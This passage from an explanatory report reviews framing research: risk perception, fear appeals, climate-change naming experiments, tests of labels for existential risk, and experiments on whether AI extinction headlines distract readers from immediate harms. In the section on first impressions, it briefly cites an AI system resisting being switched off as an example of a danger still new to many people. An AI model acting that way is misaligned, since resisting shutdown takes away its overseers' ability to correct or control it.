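In politics, people usually hear both sides. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small framing effects in the more realistic experiments, where participants saw competing frames. In experiments on limits to urban growth and on a hate group's rally, Chong and Druckman (2007) found that two strong opposing arguments tended to cancel each other out, and that repeating a weak argument did not make it strong. A weak argument could even backfire when a strong one opposed it. Someone who hears that AI is an existential threat, then hears a computer scientist call that science fiction, may end up close to their original view, or might even become more sceptical if the warning seemed weak.

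Previous exposure, which Druckman and Thomas Leeper (2012) call "pretreatment", has a similar effect. People who have already met an argument outside the laboratory react less when an experimenter presents it again. Newspapers have discussed extinction from AI since at least May 2023. If an experiment now finds that the phrase "existential risk" has little effect, the phrase may be weak, or earlier exposure to it may already have changed the participants' views.

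Party loyalty can also overwhelm a frame. *Framing Effects* summarizes a survey experiment that Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, in which voters fell back on their existing party attachments whichever way the frame pushed them. AI was not a party issue in most countries when researchers began to test messages about it, so wording had more potential to sway people. That potential will shrink if voters come to associate particular words with particular parties, as may be happening with "Super Intelligence" in the United States.

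### What makes a technology seem risky

Psychologists have a fairly good account of what makes people rate some technologies as riskier than others, which helps explain where the weights and ratings in Chong and Druckman's sum come from. In psychometric studies of risk, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nerve gas, on many qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether the harm is immediate. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together.

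*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reports that most of the qualities people perceive in hazards reduce to two factors. "Dread risk" combines a feeling of dread with lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" describes hazards that are new, unobservable, unfamiliar to science and slow to show their harm. Nuclear power scored high on both factors and bicycles scored low. Dread matters more to how people judge risk. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

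When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors put it twentieth. The experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths per year, which was low for nuclear power. Lay people may have known that number, but they also considered how bad a disaster could be and who had chosen to run the risk.

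Extinction from AI would score near the top on almost every quality in both factors. It is fatal and uncontrollable, it affects people who never agreed to it, and science has no record of it. This is a reason to doubt that the choice of noun matters much. A message that makes clear that everyone might die already evokes most of the dread, so "threat" can add only a little. The noun can matter more in vague sentences such as "AI poses risks", where the reader has to imagine the harm.

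### Benefit and risk in people's minds

In *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, Ali Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that the more beneficial people judged a technology or activity to be, the less risky they judged it. The strength of this link depended on how much they liked or disliked it overall. In the real world, though, risk and benefit often go together, because society has little reason to tolerate a dangerous technology that is useless.

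One explanation is that people judge both risk and benefit by their general feeling about a thing. Someone who likes X-rays thinks of them as useful and safe, while someone who dislikes pesticides thinks of them as useless and dangerous. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). When they gave some people little time to answer, which should make them rely more on feeling, the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger. They also told people about only the risk or only the benefit of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives, which tended to change how people judged the quality they hadn't read about. People who read that a technology was very beneficial, for instance, tended to think it less risky.

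This suggests that a word that brings a possible gain to mind should make a technology seem safer than a word that doesn't. "Risk" on its own often brings a gain to mind, at least for the English speakers in Wulff and Mata's comparison, while "threat" does not. People who read that AI is a "threat" should therefore rate it as more dangerous and less useful than people who read that it is a "risk". An experimenter could test the prediction about usefulness by adding one question about benefits.

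The difference between "existential risk" and "existential threat" should be smaller than the difference between "risk" and "threat", because "existential risk" hardly suggests a gain in the first place. Finucane and colleagues gave people explicit information about benefits, whereas a noun gives at most a faint hint of them. A sentence saying what AI is good for would probably affect perceptions more than the choice between the two words.

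### Nuclear power and Pandora's box

Nuclear power offers the longest record of how the framing of a feared technology can change. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied American television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 to the aftermath of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. They sorted the material into "packages", each built around a central idea with its own metaphors and catchphrases.

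In the 1950s and 1960s a "progress" package was almost unchallenged. In this view, atomic bombs were terrible, but "atoms for peace" would bring cheap electricity, and opponents were people afraid of change. A reactor near Detroit suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, which attracted little attention at the time. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 became a major national story. By then an opposition movement had supplied other ways to talk about reactors that journalists could use. A ready-made story makes an event easier to report, but the packages alone cannot explain the difference in coverage, because the two accidents also differed.

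Two of the later packages resemble today's arguments about AI. In "runaway", people have released a force they didn't understand and can no longer control or take back, like a genie let out of its bottle or Frankenstein's monster. The mood is fatalistic, and the framing is closer to a threat because it treats the technology itself as the agent. "Devil's bargain" presents nuclear power as a risk in the full sense, with real benefits that will be followed by terrible harm.

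The "Pandora's box" frame is related to "runaway". In the Greek myth, Pandora opens a container and releases every evil into the world. In *Biotechnology in the Public Sphere*, John Durant, Martin Bauer and George Gaskell (1998) used "Pandora's box" for coverage that calls for restraint before a new technology brings unknown dangers, and "runaway" for the fatalism that follows its adoption. The science communication researcher Matthew Nisbet later combined the two with Frankenstein's monster into one frame, in a list of frames for science debates in general.

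Combining the closed-box and open-box versions of the Pandora's box metaphor hides a difference that matters to campaigners. The first supports a pause or a ban because the box can still be kept closed, while the second suggests that it is too late. The metaphor also differs from the phrase "AI is a threat" because somebody opens the box, so it includes a human decision that the phrase leaves out.

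Gamson and Modigliani did not run an experiment. They treated media coverage and public opinion as two parallel systems that influence each other. Public support for new reactors fell as the critical packages spread, but they did not claim that one caused the other. Rising costs, accidents and a protest movement would have changed opinions in any case. Their study shows which stories people could draw on when thinking about nuclear power.

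### Nanotechnology and modified food

Nanotechnology, which works with materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, let researchers test frames before the public had formed opinions. In a 2004 national telephone survey of about 1,500 Americans, more than 80% had heard little or nothing about it. For *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (2005), Michael Cobb gave randomly chosen groups in a national telephone survey different arguments about risks, benefits or both. The arguments changed opinions, but mostly by modest amounts. This is somewhat surprising, because people who know nothing about a subject should be the easiest to sway.

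In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues found one reason why an average effect can look small. They divided about 1,800 Americans into two groups. One received only a brief definition of nanotechnology, and the other also read a paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. Earlier polls had found that people familiar with nanotechnology tended to favour it, so some researchers expected support to grow as the public learnt more.

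The balanced information split people according to their values. Those who favoured free markets and respect for authority became more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility became less likely to. Without the information, the two groups had hardly differed. Each group had apparently taken from the same two paragraphs whatever suited its general view of industry and technology. The polls had been misleading because people who bother to learn about a new technology often like technology already.

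A word could divide people in the same way. If "existential threat" made half the public more worried about AI and the other half more dismissive, the average would not move and the phrase would seem to have no effect. Researchers should therefore look at groups separately, preferably ones chosen in advance, because searching through enough groups will almost certainly turn up a difference by chance.

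In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), Druckman and Toby Bolsen tested whether adding facts makes a frame stronger. They surveyed voters leaving polling stations in Illinois on election day in 2008. Some voters read about carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in solar cells. The favourable frame stressed the cost and availability of energy, and the unfavourable one stressed health. Each frame came with or without a scientific finding. For the health frame, the finding was that mice injected with large quantities of nanotubes reacted as they do to asbestos.

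The frames affected support, but adding a scientific finding made little difference to their effect. The researchers contacted the voters again about ten days later and gave them more information to judge. People who had come to support nanotubes found favourable information more convincing and tended to interpret neutral information as favourable, while opponents did the opposite. A parallel experiment on genetically modified food had similar results.

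First impressions may therefore matter more than the short-lived effects of individual messages suggest. A frame that gives someone an initial opinion can influence how they interpret later evidence, even after they have forgotten the frame. In countries where most people have used AI, people have largely formed their first impressions of it, but particular dangers, such as an AI system that resists being switched off, may still be new to many.

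Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight away, is another unfamiliar technology that could have planetary side effects. *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering* (2022) is about support for research, not only for use. Its definition of a frame includes single words, so "threat" would count as one. But in nearly all the technology experiments, the frame was at least a sentence long, and it usually carried an argument.

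### Fear, and something to do about it

Many warnings about AI are fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to persuade people to act on it. Health campaigns have used them for decades, for instance to discourage smoking. Some critics insist that they backfire because people who are too frightened stop listening or decide that the danger isn't real.

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested that view on 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. They compared participants who saw a frightening message with those who saw a milder one or none, and found an average effect size of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they depicted the harm as both severe and likely to affect the reader personally, and when they recommended a single action, such as a vaccination, rather than a lasting habit, such as exercise. The researchers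 found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

They also examined whether it matters if a message mentions death, as 89 of the 248 did. Terror management theory, which is about how people cope with knowing they will die, predicts that such messages should work better in some situations and worse in others. The data supported none of its three predictions. This is weak evidence that the word "extinction" neither stops people from acting nor persuades them unusually well, though the messages mostly concerned individual deaths, from causes such as cancer or car crashes.

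Fear appeals tend to work better when they offer a way to avoid the danger. Psychologists distinguish between response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works ("the vaccine prevents tetanus"), and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out ("getting the vaccine is easy"). In the communication scholar Kim Witte's theory, frightened people try to control the danger if they believe in a remedy, but if they see none, they control their fear instead by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message.

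In one study from Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection (Wong and Cappella, 2009), a strong fear appeal had no effect on intentions when it gave little reassurance (−0.01) and a large effect when it gave more (0.81), with about 280 people in each comparison. Across all the studies, messages without any reassurance had weaker effects, but not harmful ones.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied threat and reassurance independently and measured what people did, not just what they intended. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when reassurance was high (effect size 0.31), and reassurance worked only when the threat was high (0.71). The strict criteria make each comparison more trustworthy, but with only six studies, one or two unusual ones could have altered the result.

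Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated the two kinds of reassurance in a later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, they found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour.

| What the message included | Effect when present | Effect when absent |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the recommended action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
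| A statement that the reader can do it | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that the recommended action works nearly doubled the effect, but telling them that they could do it made no difference. Perhaps most of the actions were so simple that nobody needed encouragement. The effects of the two statements are also hard to separate, because Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that varied them independently.

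Most of this research has little to do with AI. About 80% of the messages concerned health, and nearly half of the samples were 18 to 22 years old. Fear appeals about cancer had an effect of 0.55, but the 11 comparisons about the environment or society had an effect of only 0.06. Those 11 are the closest to a warning about AI, because the danger is collective and one person's action, such as writing to a politician, barely reduces it, whereas smokers can lower their own risk of cancer by quitting.

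"AI is an existential threat" is only half a fear appeal, because it describes a severe danger but offers nothing to do about it. Biasini and Mergier's claim that thinking in terms of threat leaves people unable to act would fit the results of Peters and colleagues if people hear "threat" without a remedy. But a speaker can add a remedy after either "risk" or "threat". "AI is an existential threat, and testing the most powerful systems before release would reduce it" should persuade more people to support testing than the warning alone, provided they believe the tests would work.

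How a speaker describes the remedy can matter too. Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study by Slovic and two colleagues on a hypothetical vaccine that lowered the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains. The benefit was identical, but people seem to value eliminating a danger more than reducing it. A law to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons might therefore attract more support if described as closing off one route to disaster than if described as slightly reducing existential risk.

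## Experiments that change only the name of a danger

Most framing experiments change a whole sentence or argument, so they can't isolate the effect of a single word. A word-swap experiment gives randomly chosen groups the same text with only one word changed. The groups should be alike, on average, in age, politics and existing fears about technology, so if one ends up clearly more worried, the word is the likely cause.

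People's choice of words may reflect their opinions, so comparing people who already use different words would not show whether the words affect opinion. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, found that word choice differed by political leaning on the websites of 26 American think tanks. Nine of the 12 conservative sites used "global warming" on more pages than "climate change", while 10 of the 14 liberal sites did the opposite. People who read conservative websites may therefore see "global warming" more often and also be more sceptical about climate change, even if the phrase did not cause their scepticism.

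Climate change is the best-studied case, partly because people have argued over its name for more than twenty years. In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz advised American conservatives to say "climate change" because it sounded "less frightening" than "global warming". Judging by their websites, conservative think tanks didn't take the advice.

### "Global warming" or "climate change"?

Schuldt and colleagues tested the names "global warming" and "climate change" in 2009 on 2,267 members of an American online panel. Half read that the world's temperature may have been "going up", a phenomenon sometimes called "global warming". The other half read that it may have been "changing", a phenomenon sometimes called "climate change". Everyone then said whether they thought this had been happening. The table shows the percentage who at least leaned towards yes.

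| Group | "Global warming" | "Climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0 | 60.2 |
| Democrats | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Independents | 69.5 | 74.0 |
| Others | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Everyone | 67.7 | 74.0 |

The wording made a difference of 16 percentage points among Republicans and almost none among Democrats. The differences among independents and others could easily be due to chance. Schuldt and colleagues suggested that a cold winter seems to contradict "warming" but not "change". "Global warming" also suggests more strongly that people are the cause, which many conservatives doubted. Most Democrats already believed in both, so the share who believed could not rise much.

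The two versions differed in more than the name, however. After a snowfall, a Republican might deny that the temperature was "going up" but agree that it was "changing", whatever the phenomenon was called. Schuldt's later research concentrated on the label, according to Lab Manager's *Climate Change Label Leads to Climate Science Acceptance*. In *Global warming vs. climate change frames*, Stefkovics and Zenovitz (2023) review the field and list two follow-up studies by Schuldt and others, from 2015 and 2017, that found the same pattern in the United States. The name therefore probably had some effect of its own in those years.

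Other researchers got different results during the same period. In a national experiment from January 2014, reported in the Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global warming vs. climate change* (2014), the term "global warming" was associated with more emotional engagement and more support for action. Gallup also compared the terms in 2014 and found only modest differences across parties and ideologies. Villar and Krosnick (2011), as summarised by Stefkovics and Zenovitz, found that Republicans thought "climate change" was the more serious problem and Democrats thought "global warming" was, but that the name made no meaningful difference in 31 European countries.

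By 2020 the effect on belief had become hard to find even in the United States. In *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, Soutter and Mottus (2020) repeated the original procedure with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data. The wording no longer had a significant effect, although conservatives in all three countries still believed less in the phenomenon than liberals did. *Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020) also reports no effect on whether people thought it was happening, but people were more inclined to blame natural causes for "climate change" than for "global warming".

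Stefkovics and Zenovitz ran the largest of these experiments, a telephone survey of about 30,000 people in 30 European countries in 2021. The name made no detectable difference to how worried people were or whether they blamed human activity. People who heard "climate change" rated its effects as slightly less bad, by 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They were also slightly more likely to think it was happening, by 0.06 points on a four-point scale. But the two versions of that question again differed in more than the name, because one asked whether the temperature had been increasing and the other asked whether the world's climate was changing. Stefkovics and Zenovitz accept that this may be why the effect was strongest on that question.

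The extra change in wording can't fully explain the 2011 result, because Soutter and Mottus repeated the original procedure and found no effect. Time probably matters too, because by 2020 people had heard both names for many years and had mostly made up their minds about the subject. Stefkovics and Zenovitz suggest that framing matters less once concern is widespread. If so, wording might matter more for AI than it did in the recent climate studies, at least among people who have not yet decided whether to worry about extinction.

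### Stronger names for the same problem

"Threat" is supposed to sound more alarming than "risk", so the closest comparison in climate research may be with names chosen to alarm people. In 2019 the *Guardian* began to prefer "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" because its editor thought "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle".

One experiment, published in 2021, put "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" into news articles. Grist, an environmental news site, reported that neither phrase changed readers' emotions, their support for climate policy or their belief that action could help. The subject of the articles, which the researchers also varied, did affect the same readers. According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), stories about the effects of climate change left readers more afraid and less hopeful than stories about action against it.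 The researchers did not measure the effect of reading "crisis" every day for years, which could build support or make people stop paying attention.

In *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to answer questions that used one of five terms. According to Grist, about 70% said they were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", compared with 65% for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" and 48% for "climate justice". The researchers found no evidence that "crisis" or "emergency" made the problem seem more urgent. The term had less effect on whether people would support climate policies or eat less red meat, though "climate justice" again scored lowest.

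The researchers think unfamiliarity made the newer terms less effective. USC Price School's *Just say "climate change"* reports that close to 90% of participants knew "climate change" and "global warming", but only 33% knew "climate justice". People who didn't know a term were generally less likely to express concern about it. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the researchers assigned the terms at random but couldn't assign familiarity. People who follow climate news closely may both know more terms and worry more.

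If the explanation is right, "existential risk" has a disadvantage that "extinction" doesn't, because many people will never have seen the phrase used about humanity. But they will have seen "threat" and "risk" often, so familiarity gives little reason to prefer either word.

Political differences were much larger than the differences between terms. Republicans were less concerned than Democrats whatever the name. The gap was wider for "climate change", which concerned 91% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, than for "climate justice", which concerned 71% and 23%. Grist suggests, based on the second gap, that "climate justice" may be polarising, but the term lowered concern in both parties.

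Goldwert, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, tested ten terms, including "climate crisis", "global heating", "carbon pollution" and "global boiling". They ran one experiment in 63 countries and repeated it in the United States. Overall, 74% of participants in the international experiment and 57% in the American one were willing to act, and the term made no difference in either. The result held across ages, incomes, levels of education and political views.

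Sources differ on how many people took part. Young (2025), in *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*, gives 6,132 for the international experiment and 1,601 for the American one, a total of 7,733. The paper's abstract gives 6,132 as the total for both. If Young's figure for the American experiment is correct, the international one had 4,531.

Goldwert and colleagues found no effect, but an ordinary significance test can't show that a word makes no difference, because a real difference may be too small for the experiment to detect. They therefore also used a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit the hypothesis that the term makes no difference and the hypothesis that it makes some. In both experiments the data strongly favoured no difference.

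However, participants read a definition of the problem before they answered, so anyone asked about "global boiling" knew that it was another name for climate change. Someone who comes across the phrase in a headline sees only the name. The experiment is therefore better evidence about articles that explain a danger than about headlines or slogans.

Goldwert and colleagues conclude that working on subtle differences in terminology is a poor use of resources. Legal Planet's *A crisis in climate communications* (2025) defends the effort because the terms in the study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues did affect people's attitudes, though they had less effect on willingness to act. That is a fair point, and writing "threat" takes no more effort than writing "risk". But the dramatic names did worse on attitudes in that study. NAAEE's *Investigating the Best Term for Global Warming* describes an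 earlier exploratory study in which "climate crisis" was the term most likely to provoke a backlash of disbelief. A campaigner who chooses a stronger word to get a stronger reaction could therefore do slightly worse.

### Labels for existential risk

The experiments closest to the dispute over AI come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. People in effective altruism had debated for years what to call their work, mostly without data. Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies in which people rated how much they liked various ideas on a seven-point scale.

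The most useful of the three studies divided about 2,100 American adults into groups. One group of 690 saw only labels, such as "existential risk reduction" or "longtermism", another 696 people saw only descriptions of the ideas, and 710 saw both. Comparing the groups can show whether people dislike a name or the idea it stands for.

People rated "global catastrophic risk reduction" well as a label alone, just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving". They rated "existential security" relatively poorly and "longtermism" particularly badly, and liked "existential risk reduction" significantly more than "longtermism". Many of the lower averages came from people who chose the neutral option, probably because they didn't know what the label meant.

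Descriptions raised the ratings of nearly all the unfamiliar labels, but "longtermism" stayed at the bottom even when people read its description without the name. That description said that influencing the future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" is a key moral priority, while the description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. People may care more about a pandemic than about the distant future. The name "longtermism" may also lower the ratings, since it is abstract and sounds like an ideology, but it doesn't fully explain them.

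The study also included a small experiment that changed only a name. It described "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" identically, as a field that tries to reduce risks from threats that "place civilization at risk". People who saw both a name and a description got one of these two names at random. At most about 355 people can have seen each name with the description, and probably fewer did, because each person rated only five items. Rethink Priorities draws no conclusion from this comparison and warns that its pilots could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

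An older result agrees with the ratings of labels alone. *Long-termism vs. existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk" in earlier Rethink Priorities tests. But it also reports that messages about longtermism and existential risk got similarly good reactions. "Longtermism" did poorly later, so the choice of description evidently matters a great deal.

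The third pilot tested names together with descriptions on about 1,200 British adults. "AI safety" averaged 6.00 out of 7, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95, "effective giving" 5.65 and "longtermism" 4.75. A randomly chosen person had about a 78% chance of rating "AI safety" above "longtermism", but only about a 51% chance of rating it above "global catastrophic risk reduction". The labels ranked did not include "existential risk".

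These studies measured how much people liked a cause, not how much the danger worried them. People may like "global catastrophic risk reduction" because it sounds like sensible work for professionals, without becoming more afraid. The results are therefore more useful to an organisation choosing its name than to a campaigner who wants voters to treat AI as urgent. People in the label-only group also rated all the labels together, so each score partly reflects comparison with the others, whereas most people outside a survey would see only one label.

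### "AI", "algorithm" and "chatbot"

Researchers have also changed the name of the technology. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer and colleagues report two experiments on terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program" for systems that help make decisions about people. The term affected how laypeople perceived the systems, including how complex they seemed and how much people trusted them. Two research teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same kind of system because one called it "AI" and the other an "algorithm".

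Later researchers tested related wording. In two preregistered studies, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) found that people consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot" (*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*). In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), 954 people judged fictitious products described with or without human-like language. Certain combinations of product and human-like language seemed to influence trust more than the language alone. If "threat" makes AI sound like an agent with intentions, the word's effect may likewise depend on whether the reader is thinking of a film recommender or an autonomous weapon.

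Names for a technology may have clearer effects than names for climate change because they give more information. A job applicant told that "AI" rejected them will probably imagine a different machine from one told that a "computer program" did. "Climate emergency" and "climate change" refer to the same phenomenon, which most people already know about. "AI risk" and "AI threat" seem to fall in between, since both name the same technology but may suggest different things about its intentions.

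### "Risk" against "threat"

None of these experiments compares "risk" with "threat", for AI or any other danger, so they provide no direct evidence on whether people find an "AI threat" more alarming than an "AI risk", or an "existential threat" more alarming than an "existential risk".

The nearest comparison is in the remaining Rethink Priorities pilot, in which about 1,400 Americans rated short descriptions of causes. Half read about "ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". The others read about preventing "possible threats" from advanced AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". Across the causes tested, people generally liked the more controversial descriptions less. But the second AI description also mentions extinction and leaves out safety and regulation, so a difference in ratings between the two could not be attributed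 to the word "threat" in particular.

A direct test would compare "AI poses a risk to humanity" with "AI poses a threat to humanity" in otherwise identical articles. Researchers would ask readers how worried they were and whether they would support a particular law. They would also ask about AI's intentions, its usefulness and who should prevent the harm, since the two words supposedly differ on these points. If both groups gave the same answers, the distinctions that sociologists draw between risk and threat would matter little for persuading the public.

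Two more groups could read "existential risk" or "existential threat", to test whether the word "existential" already causes most of the alarm. It would also help to show some people only a headline and others a full explanation, as Rethink Priorities did. Judging by the climate results, any effect of the wording would probably be larger for the headline.

### How many people a test needs

The number of people required depends on the size of the effect, measured by Cohen's d. A standard formula for comparing two equal groups is:

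n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The middle column below shows how large each effect would be on a question to which about half the people say yes.

| Effect size (d) | Difference in percentage points | People per group |
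|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 6,280 |

In the experiment by Schuldt and colleagues, average belief on the seven-point scale was 5.30 for "climate change" and 5.05 for "global warming", with a typical spread of about 1.82. That gives d = 0.25 / 1.82, or about 0.14, for which the formula gives a required sample of roughly 800 people per group. The experiment had about 1,100 per group, so it was large enough to detect an effect of this size.

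Solving the same formula for effect size gives the smallest effect between two terms that each of the other climate experiments had an 80% chance of detecting. The group sizes are approximate and assume that the researchers divided people evenly.

| Experiment | People per term | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwert and colleagues, United States | 160–180 | 0.30 |
| Goldwert and colleagues, 63 countries | 500–570 | 0.17 |
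| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues | 1,030 | 0.12 |
| Soutter and Mottus | 2,860 | 0.07 |
| Stefkovics and Zenovitz | 15,000 | 0.03 |

All five experiments could easily have detected a medium effect of 0.5, so the idea that a new name for climate change transforms public opinion is no longer credible. The experiments are less able to rule out small effects. In the American experiment by Goldwert and colleagues, a difference of about 10 percentage points in people's willingness to act between two particular terms might not be clearly distinguishable from chance. In their international experiment, the same is true of a difference of about 5 points. The Bayesian analysis makes a general effect of terminology unlikely, but it pools all the terms, so it can't rule out a small difference between any two of them.

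The European survey's estimate is much more precise. Worry about "global warming" and "climate change" differed by 0.01 points on a five-point scale, and the margin of error excludes a difference of more than about 0.04. Europeans therefore worry almost equally under either name, at least on average and when interviewed by telephone. These studies have no comparably precise result for "crisis", "emergency" or any label containing "existential".

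Researchers need a larger sample to detect opposite reactions in different groups, such as those Villar and Krosnick found among Republicans and Democrats. If half the sample belongs to each party, detecting a difference of 0.1 between the parties' reactions takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

A test comparing "risk" with "threat" would need about 3,100 people in total to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. To have the same chance of detecting that the effect is 0.1 smaller when the words follow "existential", it would need about 12,500.

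## Experiments with messages about AI's dangers

Researchers have tested whole messages about AI's dangers, including headlines, articles, slogans and a public talk. These tests can't isolate the effect of a single word, but they can show whether warnings of extinction change what people believe or make them less concerned about immediate harms.

### Whether extinction headlines distract readers

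After the extinction statement of May 2023, several people in AI ethics objected that such warnings would distract the public from harms AI was already causing. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

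In each experiment, three main groups of readers saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants in the first study then rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" several outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. In the second study, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's answers.

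| Judgement | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
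| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass that threshold by chance if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted values correct for the number of tests.

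People who read the existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms were no lower, and in the first study they were higher. Reading about one danger may make people more suspicious of the technology in general.

The second study found a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which is the result that best fits the distraction hypothesis. After adjustment, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study found a small rise, with an implied margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Chance alone would not easily explain the gap between the two studies. In the second study, half of the participants were British, and every participant rated only one statement of each kind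 instead of all of them. Either difference may have affected the results. Hoes and Gilardi therefore found some evidence of distraction, but it is weak because the fall did not recur in the third study.

In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally for impact, which is odd if they had human extinction in mind. They may have rated anything serious near the top of the scale, which left little room to rate extinction higher, or they may have found extinction too hard to imagine.

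### Laws, grants and web searches

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, notes a limit of the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. They are evidence against the idea that reading about extinction distracts individuals from AI's other harms, but they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. For example, a government minister could read about extinction, remain just as worried about biased hiring software, and still give the only available slot in the parliamentary timetable to extinction.

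An AI governance analyst, who is closer to the existential-risk side of the dispute, looked for signs that publicity about the extinction statement had crowded out institutions' other concerns in the months that followed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits better with the hypothesis that talk of extinction distracts from other harms. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said in advance that existing international processes could best handle those wider harms.

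Funding for AI ethics also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

The analyst also used a statistical model of Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other AI subjects, and found no clear effect for most of them. When searches about existential risk rose, searches about AI ethics and copyright fell slightly, but searches about the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of talk about extinction, increased.

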